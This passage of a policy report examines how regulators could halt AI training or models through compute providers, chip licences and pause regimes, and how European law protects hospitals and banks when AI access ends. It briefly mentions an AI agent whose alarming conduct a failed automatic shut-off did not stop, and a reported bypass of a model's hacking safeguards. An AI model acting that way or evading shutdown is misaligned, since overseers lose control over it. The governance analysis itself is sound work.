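A developer may also refuse to stop, or be unable to. Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed in 2024 that regulators should then be able to act through the compute provider. Providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and limit or end access for those who break the rules.

No law sets out a full procedure for this. Suppose Northlight, the fictional developer, rents 10,000 H100s in Finland for a new training run, while another cluster there serves its finished model to hospitals. Enforcement might go as follows:

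1. **Early warning.** The provider counts Northlight's chip-hours and warns it at set fractions of a legal threshold. Ansari describes a proposal of this kind by Egan and Heim, which would not require the provider to see the customer's data or code. At 40 per cent utilisation the run would reach half of 10²⁵ operations after about 15 days.
2. **Order.** The regulator concludes that the run is dangerous and sends the provider an order that names the company, the job, the legal basis and an expiry date.
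3. **Matching.** The provider finds every account that Northlight controls, using its KYC records.
4. **Separation.** It works out which chips are training the new model and which are serving hospitals.
5. **Preservation.** It keeps the logs and the latest saved copy of the model, so that investigators can examine them and Northlight can resume if the regulator was wrong.
6. **Cut-off.** It ends the training job. If Northlight restarts it, the provider disconnects those racks. It suspends the whole account only as a last resort, because that would also stop the hospitals' service.
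7. **Follow-up.** The regulator warns other providers, in case Northlight moves the job, and either renews the order or lets it expire.

The provider could carry out the sixth step in minutes. The fourth is much harder if Northlight has mixed the two kinds of work or disguised one as the other. A flag from a classifier with the 95 per cent accuracy that Ansari cites would be a good reason to question the customer, but would not justify a cut-off by itself. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 of the other jobs, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged jobs would not be training runs.

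The scheme also can't reach a developer that owns its data centres, unless the law treats that company as its own provider, in which case it would be policing itself. Even an independent provider may have a conflict of interest. SpaceX, which reportedly rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, sells a competing model. If a regulator ordered SpaceX to cut Anthropic off, SpaceX would gain from reading the order broadly. Written limits on what the provider may stop would help Anthropic as much as its customers.

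### Proposals for an international pause

If one country stops a dangerous training run, the developer or a rival can start another elsewhere. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that governments would build together to halt training above an agreed amount of compute. One co-author works at PauseAI, which campaigns for such a pause.

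Under the proposal, governments would track chips, their components and their users from the factory onwards, and limit production and exports. They would also change the hardware so that it could enforce the limits, for example by shutting down a large cluster remotely or automatically. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these three measures to the legs of a tripod, since a cap on chips is little use if nobody knows where the chips are.

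To enforce a limit on total operations, the hardware would have to both cap each chip's operations and control which chips can work together, which the proposal calls a fixed set. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations and a developer has 1,000 H100s. Each chip could then have a cap of 10²² operations, which it would reach after 292 days at 40 per cent utilisation. But a developer who linked 10,000 chips with the same cap could reach 10²⁶, ten times the limit. The cap also counts every operation, so a chip that had spent 292 days drafting hospital letters would stop too unless someone renewed its allowance.

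Most of the components that could support a pause of this kind are not ready. The ratings below come from Ansari, except those for inspections, bandwidth limits and the secure processor, which come from Scher and Thiergart (2024).

| Building block | Purpose in a pause | Stated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider billing records | Show who uses a lot of compute | Deployable now |
| Monitoring of power use | Find large clusters | Deployable now for rough detection, but nobody has published its rate of false alarms |
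| KYC checks | Connect accounts with their owners | Near-term, because providers would have to coordinate |
| Inspections and cameras | Confirm that declared chips stay in place | Could start immediately, with access to the sites |
| Limits on bandwidth between groups of chips | Prevent large training runs | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Check and restrict what the chip does | Under two years to design and test one version, which owners could then add to existing chips |
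| Metering and caps inside the chip | Enforce the limit automatically | 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to spread |

If chip companies had started on built-in caps in December 2026, the caps would be widespread between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that developers could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. They admit that not all their mechanisms are ready, especially those that change hardware. A pause this decade would have to rely mainly on inspectors, existing records and the goodwill of the countries being inspected.

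Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could often make up for the missing technology, if governments wanted an agreement badly enough. They would also use whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. Because a determined country could spread a secret run across many sites, they warn that inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres. They suggest tracking the chips from a known starting point, which they consider more reliable than searching for hidden buildings.

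Of the measures in the table, the bandwidth limit would interfere least with ordinary services. Chips that are training a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip used to answer questions sends out only a little text. Inspectors could let each group of 128 chips communicate freely inside the group but allow very little data in and out. A hospital's assistant would still work, but a group of 128 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ operations by itself.

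A pause triggered by the amount of compute will miss some dangers, though. The agent that reached the chatbot in September caused alarm because of what it did, and a compute limit would have stopped it only if the run had been large enough. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a compute limit because tests of a model can't reveal dangers that nobody has thought to test for. That reason is fair, but regulators would still need a way to respond to bad behaviour below the limit. The limit also becomes too high as developers need less compute for the same performance, so Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less compute.

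### Off switches inside chips

Some researchers want to build an off switch into AI chips, because a provider can't disconnect a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen and an inspector can't visit it. The simplest design is a shutdown command that a government or manufacturer would send over the internet. A smuggler could defeat it by keeping the chip offline.

The alternative is a chip that stops unless someone renews its licence. Ansari describes a version by James Petrie that would put up to 10,000 small security blocks on each chip:

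1. The chip generates a random number.
2. The licensing authority signs a licence for that number, granting an allowance of computation.
3. Each block checks the signature with a key fixed in the silicon.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works.
5. When it reaches zero, the blocks stop the essential circuits until a new licence arrives.

Each security block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion, or 0.5 per cent. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but they would be physically exposed across the chip. A single secure processor in a tamper-proof case would be easier to protect, but all the security would depend on it, and nobody has established how much it would slow the chip. Researchers have not yet shown a working prototype of either design.

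Nvidia opposes any such switch. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building one into chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He pointed to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It gave officials a way to read encrypted messages, but the cryptographer Matt Blaze soon found a flaw that let users block that access. Many security specialists likewise think that a deliberate weakness rarely remains usable only by the people it was meant for. Reber distinguished a built-in switch from software that lets owners find or wipe their own phones, because the owner chooses to use that software.

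Nvidia also has sales to protect. On 31 July 2025, less than a week before Reber wrote this, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, had backdoors, which Nvidia denied. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and claims by American experts that tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature.

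Reber's security objection is strongest against the shutdown command, since anyone who stole the signing key could turn off millions of chips at once. Stealing a licensing key would do much less harm, because the thief could mainly keep smuggled chips running. But an attacker who disabled the licensing authority would stop every honest owner's chips as their licences ran out. Longer licences reduce that danger but weaken control over smuggled chips. With a 30-day licence, a hospital's provider would have up to a month to fix a problem. A smuggler with 1,000 H100s could do about 10²⁴ operations before the chips stopped, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

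Petrie and his colleagues recommend open designs for the secure processor, which would let Chinese engineers look for hidden functions. But open designs wouldn't settle who issues the licences. If the United States did, China would be foolish to run anything important on the chips, and a cautious government in Malaysia or Germany might reach the same conclusion. If every licence needed the approval of both the United States and China, either could stop the chips during an unrelated dispute. Until governments solve that problem, location checks are much easier to get them to accept, because the checks can't disable anything.

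### Stopping a dangerous system without stopping a hospital

The June order is a poor model for an emergency power. One official could impose it without outside review, using export law in a way that Greenberg Traurig calls an escalation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic would also benefit if that process were slow, so a law would have to let the government act quickly.

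An emergency law would also have to deal with disputed evidence. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Mythos's full hacking abilities through Fable 5, which Anthropic denies. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The law could require the department to consult such a body before issuing an order if there is time, and within a day or two of issuing it if there isn't.

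Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. It would rate how much a method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. Such a score would give officials a reason for acting or holding back that they could explain to a court. But the companies would be grading their own products' failures, and the system covers misuse by people, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's agent.

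How narrow an order can be depends on the danger. If some customers might misuse a model, the developer can cut off those customers or block one kind of request, and keep serving hospitals. If the model behaves dangerously when it has tools, exempting hospitals would leave the danger in place, but the developer could remove the tools and let doctors keep using the model through plain text. If somebody has stolen the weights, cutting off customers does not stop the thief from using the model.

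Pausing training should need less evidence than withdrawing a model that people use. The developer can resume from a saved copy, and most of the cost is idle chips. An 11-day pause of Northlight's 10,000 H100s would cost about $5.3 million, assuming $2 an hour for each chip, and this would fall mainly on the company whose conduct is in question. Withdrawing a model disrupts thousands of customers, some of whom may have no safe substitute.

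A law could let a regulator stop a training run for, say, two weeks on reasonable suspicion, and a deployed model for 72 hours only on evidence of serious and imminent harm. Either order would then lapse unless a court or independent panel renewed it. Under such a rule, Fable 5 might still have gone offline on 12 June, but the government would have had to show its evidence to a court or panel by 15 June to keep it offline.

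The panel should also see how long the shutdown took, which services it stopped by mistake and whether the system was actually off. OpenAI did not learn that its automatic shut-off didn't work until it needed it. Regulators that plan to rely on a provider's switch could require regular tests on a training cluster, where a failure would not interrupt anybody's treatment.

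## Rules for continuity when access ends

An emergency law could make shutdowns rarer and narrower, but the Irish hospital would still sometimes lose its assistant because of a government order, a retired model or a data centre fire. A contingency rule would require the hospital and its suppliers to prepare for these losses. European law already contains parts of such a rule, but most of them protect banks rather than hospitals, and none can make an American company disobey its own government.

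### What a contingency rule has to contain

| Part | What the hospital and its suppliers would have to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of dependencies | List every layer the assistant needs, including the suppliers' own suppliers | The list stops at the vendor |
| Minimum notice | Warn the hospital a fixed number of days before withdrawing a model or service | The vendor gets the warning and sits on it |
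| Export of data and settings | Hand over letters, logs, instructions and configuration in a format that other software can read | The files arrive, but nothing else can use them |
| Tested exit plan | Move the service to another supplier as an exercise, and time it | Nobody has tried the plan since somebody wrote it |
| Fallback | Keep a second approved model, or a manual procedure | The second model runs in the same cloud region |
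| Reserved capacity | Hold a contractual right to enough compute for the fallback | The contract promises only "reasonable efforts" |
| Duty to report | Tell a regulator about serious outages and withdrawals | Nobody compares the reports |

Each company in a supply chain can use up some of the notice period before telling its own customers, so the period has to be long enough for the last customer. If a vendor needs 30 days to choose and install a new model and a hospital then needs 60 to approve it, the vendor must hear at least 90 days ahead. Requiring every company to pass on a notice within a day or two, before it has found a replacement, would take almost no effort and recover much of the lost time.

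Doctors can always write the letters themselves, which is the only fallback that needs no other supplier. Writing all 200 would take them about 33 hours a day between them. Writing only the 50 most urgent letters the same day would take about eight hours, but the other 150 would pile up. A manual procedure therefore suits a failure that lasts days, and only if staff practise it occasionally.

Reserved capacity is the most expensive part. At $2 an hour for each chip, a server with eight H100s costs about $140,000 a year whether or not anyone uses it, while the hospital pays €60,000 a year for the whole assistant. Twenty hospitals could share one server for $7,000 each a year. The server could probably handle all twenty at once, because 4,000 short letters a day is a light load for eight chips. A bank that answers millions of customers would need far more chips, and in an emergency its competitors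 would be looking for the same ones.

### Why an AI service is harder to move than files

A company that moves its files to a new storage provider can compare hashes to confirm that every copy is identical. It can't check a move to a new AI service this way, because two models that receive the same request write different answers.

The vendor can copy its prompts, the written instructions that tell the model how to behave, in seconds, but it probably refined them over months to suit one model. Another model may fail to follow an instruction, or format the letter in a way that the hospital's record system rejects.

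If the vendor fine-tuned the model on medical letters, the developer that hosts it normally keeps the resulting weights, because they contain the developer's own model. The vendor can take its training examples and fine-tune another model elsewhere. It can take the weights only if it started from an open-weight model, one that anyone can download.

The assistant's search tool has a similar problem. It stores each passage of the clinical guidelines as a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and those numbers work only with the model that produced them. If the vendor changes models, it has to process every passage again.

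A vendor that runs its own model also has to consider whether its code will work on different chips. Programmers often write the fastest code for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, and that code won't run on Google's or Amazon's chips without changes. Common tools such as PyTorch handle much of the difference, so the model will usually run, though perhaps slowly until an engineer has tuned it.

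The safety tests take longest. Suppose the hospital will accept a dangerous error in at most one letter in 1,000. Doctors check 500 letters from the new model and find no such error. This proves little, because a model that made dangerous errors at exactly that rate would pass the test 61 per cent of the time:

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

To be 95 per cent confident, the doctors would need to check about 3,000 letters without finding a dangerous error, which would take 250 hours at five minutes a letter. An exit plan that names an untested second model leaves this work until the first model is no longer available.

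### How much a second provider helps

A provider that is down 0.5 per cent of the time is unavailable for

0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 hours a year.

If the vendor adds a second provider that is just as reliable, and the two fail independently, both will be down together for

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 ≈ 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes a year.

Suppose that 10 per cent of each provider's failures have a cause that stops both, such as a fault in a cloud region they share. These shared failures last 0.0005 × 8,760 ≈ 4.4 hours a year. The remaining failures overlap by chance for 0.0045 × 0.0045 × 8,760 ≈ 0.2 hours. Both providers are therefore down at once for about 4.6 hours a year, 21 times as long as if all their failures were independent.

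A third provider with the same weakness would reduce shared downtime by only about another 11 minutes. If the vendor instead moved one provider to a different region or login service, cutting the shared portion from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, both would be down together for only about 39 minutes. The vendor should therefore look for shared layers before it pays for more suppliers, and finding those layers is the main practical use of the inventory.

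Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often AI providers fail at the same time. The closest data come from European finance. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* summarises 3,383 major technology failures that financial firms reported for 2025. About 29 per cent began with an outside provider, and roughly a third affected more than one country. These figures show that shared suppliers matter, but not how often two given suppliers fail on the same day.

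Switching also takes time. If the first provider has ten outages a year and staff need half an hour to notice each one and change over, that adds five hours of downtime, slightly more than the shared failures cause. Form3, a British payments company, avoids this delay by running its service on several clouds at once, so payments continue when one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. This works for payments because the same program gives the same result on every cloud. A hospital running two models at once would have to approve both, and doctors would get letters in two styles.

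The calculation also assumes that failures are accidents. If American developers make both of the vendor's models, one US government order could stop both for weeks.

### What existing law requires

Four sets of rules cover parts of the problem in Europe. The table shows how they stood in early December 2026.

| Part | DORA (EU financial firms) | Data Act (EU cloud customers) | UK critical third parties | AI Act (high-risk systems) |
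|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Register of technology contracts | None | Providers map their critical services | None |
| Notice | Contracts must state a period | Limits the notice a customer must give | No fixed period | None |
| Export | Contracts must cover the return of data | Yes, with deadlines | Providers plan for an orderly end to services | None |
| Tested exit plan | Yes, for critical functions | None | Left to financial firms | None |
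| Fallback | The exit plan must identify alternatives | None | Providers test scenarios | A suggested method |
| Reserved capacity | General duty to keep redundant capacity | None | None | None |
| Reporting | Major incidents | None | Major incidents | Incidents that cause serious harm |

#### DORA

Suppose an Irish bank uses the same assistant to answer customers' letters. Unlike the hospital, it has to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other EU financial firms since January 2025.

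DORA requires the bank to keep a register of its contracts for technology services and give it to its supervisor. For services that support a "critical or important function", the register must also include the main subcontractors. The bank must document, test and review an exit strategy for these services. Its contract must set a transition period during which the provider keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere, although DORA doesn't specify how long. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* adds that contracts must cover disaster recovery, data portability, termination rights, inspections and subcontracting.

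This is close to a full contingency rule, but the bank decides which of its functions are critical. If it decides that letter-writing is not critical, it needs no exit strategy for the assistant, even if it no longer has the staff to write the letters by hand. Supervisors can challenge that classification only if they notice it.

European supervisors used the banks' registers to find the suppliers that many firms share. In November 2025 they published a list of critical providers, 19 in all according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. The list includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Supervisors can inspect these providers and recommend changes. They can fine a provider that withholds information but can't force it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national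 authorities can order banks to stop using the provider, which would itself end the banks' access.

Supervisors may also have less power over the American groups than the list suggests, because it names some of their EU subsidiaries, while the US parent company may make the important decisions. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts among banks' risk managers about how much control the list gives regulators over cloud providers.

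DORA's text changed little for AI in 2026, but supervisors began applying it more directly. On 31 July the three European supervisory authorities told financial firms how to manage the risks of frontier AI models, the most capable ones. Their statement deals mostly with cyber risk and creates no new duties for AI developers. However, banks will probably now ask developers more questions about resilience and subcontractors, and some will write the answers into contracts.

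The hospital has much less protection. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires hospitals to take business continuity measures, such as backups and crisis management, but not to have a tested plan for replacing an AI supplier. A bank that classified its marketing letters as critical could therefore have a better legal safeguard for them than a hospital has for its patients' discharge letters.

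#### The Data Act

The EU Data Act has given cloud customers in every industry a right to switch providers since September 2025. Providers can't require more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to help the customer move, or up to seven months if that is technically unworkable. It must keep the service running during the move and keep the data available for at least 30 days afterwards.

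Providers have been able to charge customers what a switch costs the provider, but from 12 January 2027 the law bans any charge for switching. Providers can still charge a vendor that permanently uses two clouds as a precaution for the cost of moving data between them.

The right covers the customer's data and digital assets, but not the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. The hospital could take its letters, logs and prompts, but probably not fine-tuned weights built on the developer's own model. A service that rents chips is almost certainly one of the "data processing services" the Data Act covers, but it is unclear whether a hosted model sold by the request is one too.

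As Cursor's case showed, none of this applies when the provider ends the contract. The Data Act could close that gap fairly easily by giving customers the same 30 days of service and data access in that case. But legislation is moving in the other direction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed exempting many custom-made services and smaller providers from much of the switching rules under older contracts.

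#### The UK regime for critical third parties

British regulators can make rules directly for a supplier to the financial industry once the Treasury has designated it as a critical third party. The first four suppliers, designated from 13 July 2026, were the European or British subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

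Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that these companies must test how their critical services would cope with severe disruption, assess themselves, and report major incidents in stages to regulators and the firms affected. Regulators can also commission an outside expert to review these companies. The rules cover only the services that matter to the whole financial system.

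The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) stresses that banks still have to do their own contingency planning. According to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, from 2027 they must also give regulators more detail about the third parties they rely on, which should bring UK reporting closer to the registers that DORA requires.

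None of the nine companies is mainly an AI developer, though the big cloud companies host many developers' models. A committee of MPs recommended in January that the Treasury designate AI and cloud providers. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the committee welcomed the July decisions but said the government might later need to designate particular AI firms. Without such a designation, if a developer withdrew a model that several British banks used, the cloud company hosting it would have to report disruption to its own critical services, but the developer would have no duty to the regulators.

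Much of the work of British and European regulators overlaps. Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* describes an agreement they signed in January 2026 to exchange information about critical providers and coordinate inspections. The agreement could help them spot a weakness that banks in London and Frankfurt share.

#### The AI Act's robustness duty

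The AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, whether in the system itself or in its surroundings. The Act mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this.

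The duty falls on the company that puts the system on the market, here the Dublin vendor. The American developer of the underlying model has no duty to keep it available. It is debatable whether a supplier's decision to withdraw a model counts as a fault. A vendor would be safer planning for withdrawal, and technical standards may eventually settle the question.

None of these duties applied to high-risk systems in 2026. An amending law that took effect in July moved the start date for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An emergency triage tool therefore has no legal robustness duty for another year, and the hospital's letter-writing assistant is probably not high-risk.

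The Act could even delay a vendor's switch to a fallback model. If a vendor makes a major change to a high-risk system that it hadn't planned for in the original assessment, the system may need a new assessment before the vendor can sell it. Replacing the underlying model could well count as such a change. A vendor can avoid this by including the fallback model in the first assessment, which is another reason to test it early.

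### Europe's plan for a less dependent cloud

These laws help customers move between suppliers, but most of the large suppliers are American. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed regulation, gives European providers' share of the EU cloud market as 15 per cent in 2022, down from 29 per cent in 2017, with no recovery since. Three non-European companies hold more than 70 per cent. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* cites a steeper fall, from 26 to 10 per cent between 2017 and 2020. The two sets of figures are probably based on different definitions of the market.

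On 3 June 2026 the European Commission published a proposal that would grade cloud services by how well they resist foreign control, as Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* explains. Nine days later the United States suspended Claude Fable 5. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* argues that the suspension made the case for the proposal better than any policy paper could.

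| Level | Main requirement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider stores and processes data within the EU | The provider itself |
| 2 | The provider shows independence from foreign countries and discloses its software suppliers | An independent auditor |
| 3 | Europeans own and control the provider, unless the Commission has approved its home country | An independent auditor |
| 4 | The provider fully controls its software supply chain, free of foreign interference | An independent auditor |

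Public bodies would have to buy at least level 1. Governments would decide which of their activities need a higher level, and the Commission expects only about 1 per cent of public services to need level 4. The proposal names embargoes and sanctions among the risks it addresses, and tells public buyers to consider using more than one cloud.

Even level 4 would not have protected the hospital from losing Fable 5. The proposal counts remote access to an AI system as a cloud service, but excludes the system itself and the model it runs on. A hospital could rent from a wholly European cloud, with European staff and software, and still depend on a model that an American developer can be ordered to withdraw. The Commission could close this gap by grading hosted models too, though few would reach the upper levels today.

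Critics disagree about whether the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act goes too far or not far enough. The European Parliament research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) says that mostly non-European companies consider it discriminatory. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso expect it to preserve the status quo, partly because the strict levels apply only where an activity helps to preserve "public order". Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* notes that only 15 of 120 points in a tender would purely favour European suppliers, and that public bodies could stay with an American company if the alternatives were disproportionately expensive.

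The second criticism seems more persuasive as long as most purchases need only level 1, because American companies already run data centres in Europe. Parliament and the Council were still considering the proposal in November 2026, and they have time to change it because the EU aims to adopt it in late 2027.

The proposal would also create a EuroCloud Federation, through which public bodies could lend one another idle computing capacity. The Commission budgets about €21 million for it from 2028 to 2034, funded by members' annual fees, which would start at around €75,000 and fall to about €30,000 as more joined. The money would pay for running the exchange, not for chips. The federation could help if one city's provider failed, but much less if a foreign withdrawal affected every member at once, because few would have idle capacity left.

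### Public compute and the chips inside it

European governments also pay for their own supercomputers. JUPITER, which opened in Jülich, Germany, in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million. The EU has also selected sites for "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to similar machines.

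The planned "AI gigafactories" would be much larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of them, or €4 billion each if all five are built. At an assumed €25,000 a chip, the chips for one site would cost €2.5 billion. If the sites used Nvidia's products, most of the public money would go to an American designer and its Taiwanese manufacturer.

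Europe has no quick way around this. The French company SiPearl has designed a processor for JUPITER, but TSMC manufactures it and it isn't an AI chip like the H100. TSMC's new plant in Dresden will make older types of chip. The Commission wants to support European designs and hopes to have a revised Chips Act in the second quarter of 2027, but a competitive AI chip designed and made in Europe is probably many years away.

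Public compute still weakens a foreign government's control, because chips already running in Jülich are much harder to shut off than a hosted model. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, JUPITER would lose only about 110 of its 24,000 chips a year. If the United States refused to sell any more, the machine could keep working for years, though it would fall further behind newer machines. Some researchers propose chips that stop working without a monthly licence, which would remove most of this protection.

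A hospital couldn't simply move its assistant to JUPITER, however. Machines like JUPITER mainly serve research projects that apply for time in advance, while a hospital needs answers at any hour. The hospital would also need the 3,000 checked letters, an open-weight model and staff to run it. A modest public service that kept a few tested open models running for hospitals and councils would do more for continuity than another very large training machine, and would need far fewer chips.

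### Withdrawals that the rules soften, and those they can't

| Why access ends | What helps most | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retires the model | Notice passed down the chain, and a tested replacement | The cost of testing again |
| The provider drops a customer | A transition period in the contract, as under DORA | Customers outside finance must negotiate one |
| Outage | A second provider that shares few layers with the first | Shared faults and switching time |
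| Shortage | Reserved capacity | Few customers can afford much |
| Insolvency | A contractual right to the return of data | Nobody has to keep the model running |
| Attack on a data centre | Copies in another country, and a manual procedure | Laws that keep data at home may forbid the copies |
| Sanctions or an export order | A fallback outside the foreign government's reach | The original service stops anyway |

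The rules work best when a company itself decides to end access. A developer loses little by giving six months' notice instead of one, and if it breaks its promise, a regulator can fine it or a court can award damages. Notice and transition clauses both fail when a government orders the cutoff. If the US government forbids an American company to serve a customer in Dublin, the company faces criminal penalties at home for continuing the service, and its contract probably excuses it for stopping.

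The EU's blocking statute, which is meant for this conflict, forbids European companies, including the European subsidiaries of American ones, from complying with certain foreign sanctions, chiefly American measures on Cuba and Iran. The EU could extend it to other sanctions. But the threat of penalties in Europe doesn't keep a service running if the engineers who operate it are in the United States, and the subsidiary may prefer to pay the European fine rather than violate the American sanctions.

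Diplomacy could do more than regulation here. When the US Treasury sanctions a company, it often issues a temporary licence that lets others wind down their dealings with it. European governments could ask Washington to include a similar wind-down period in export orders on AI models, such as 30 days for hospitals and emergency services, unless their own use poses the danger. Washington could refuse, but agreeing would usually do it little harm.

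Otherwise the hospital has to rely on a fallback that the order doesn't cover, which rules out a second American model. A European provider is better, although one with American banks or customers may also hesitate to serve somebody under US sanctions. An open-weight model on a server in Ireland is the safest choice, because nobody can recall weights that the hospital already holds.

Preparing such a fallback may look like poor value to a single hospital. Checking 3,000 letters at €60 an hour costs €15,000, or €30,000 a year if the model needs retesting twice a year as it changes. The 19 days without Fable 5 would have cost the hospital about €38,000, so it would break even only if it expected a similar loss in roughly four years out of five. If 20 hospitals with similar letters shared the testing, each would pay €1,500 a year, and testing would be worthwhile if the yearly chance of such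 a loss were above about 4 per cent. A contingency rule for hospitals should therefore let them meet the testing duty jointly, or put it on the vendor that serves them all.
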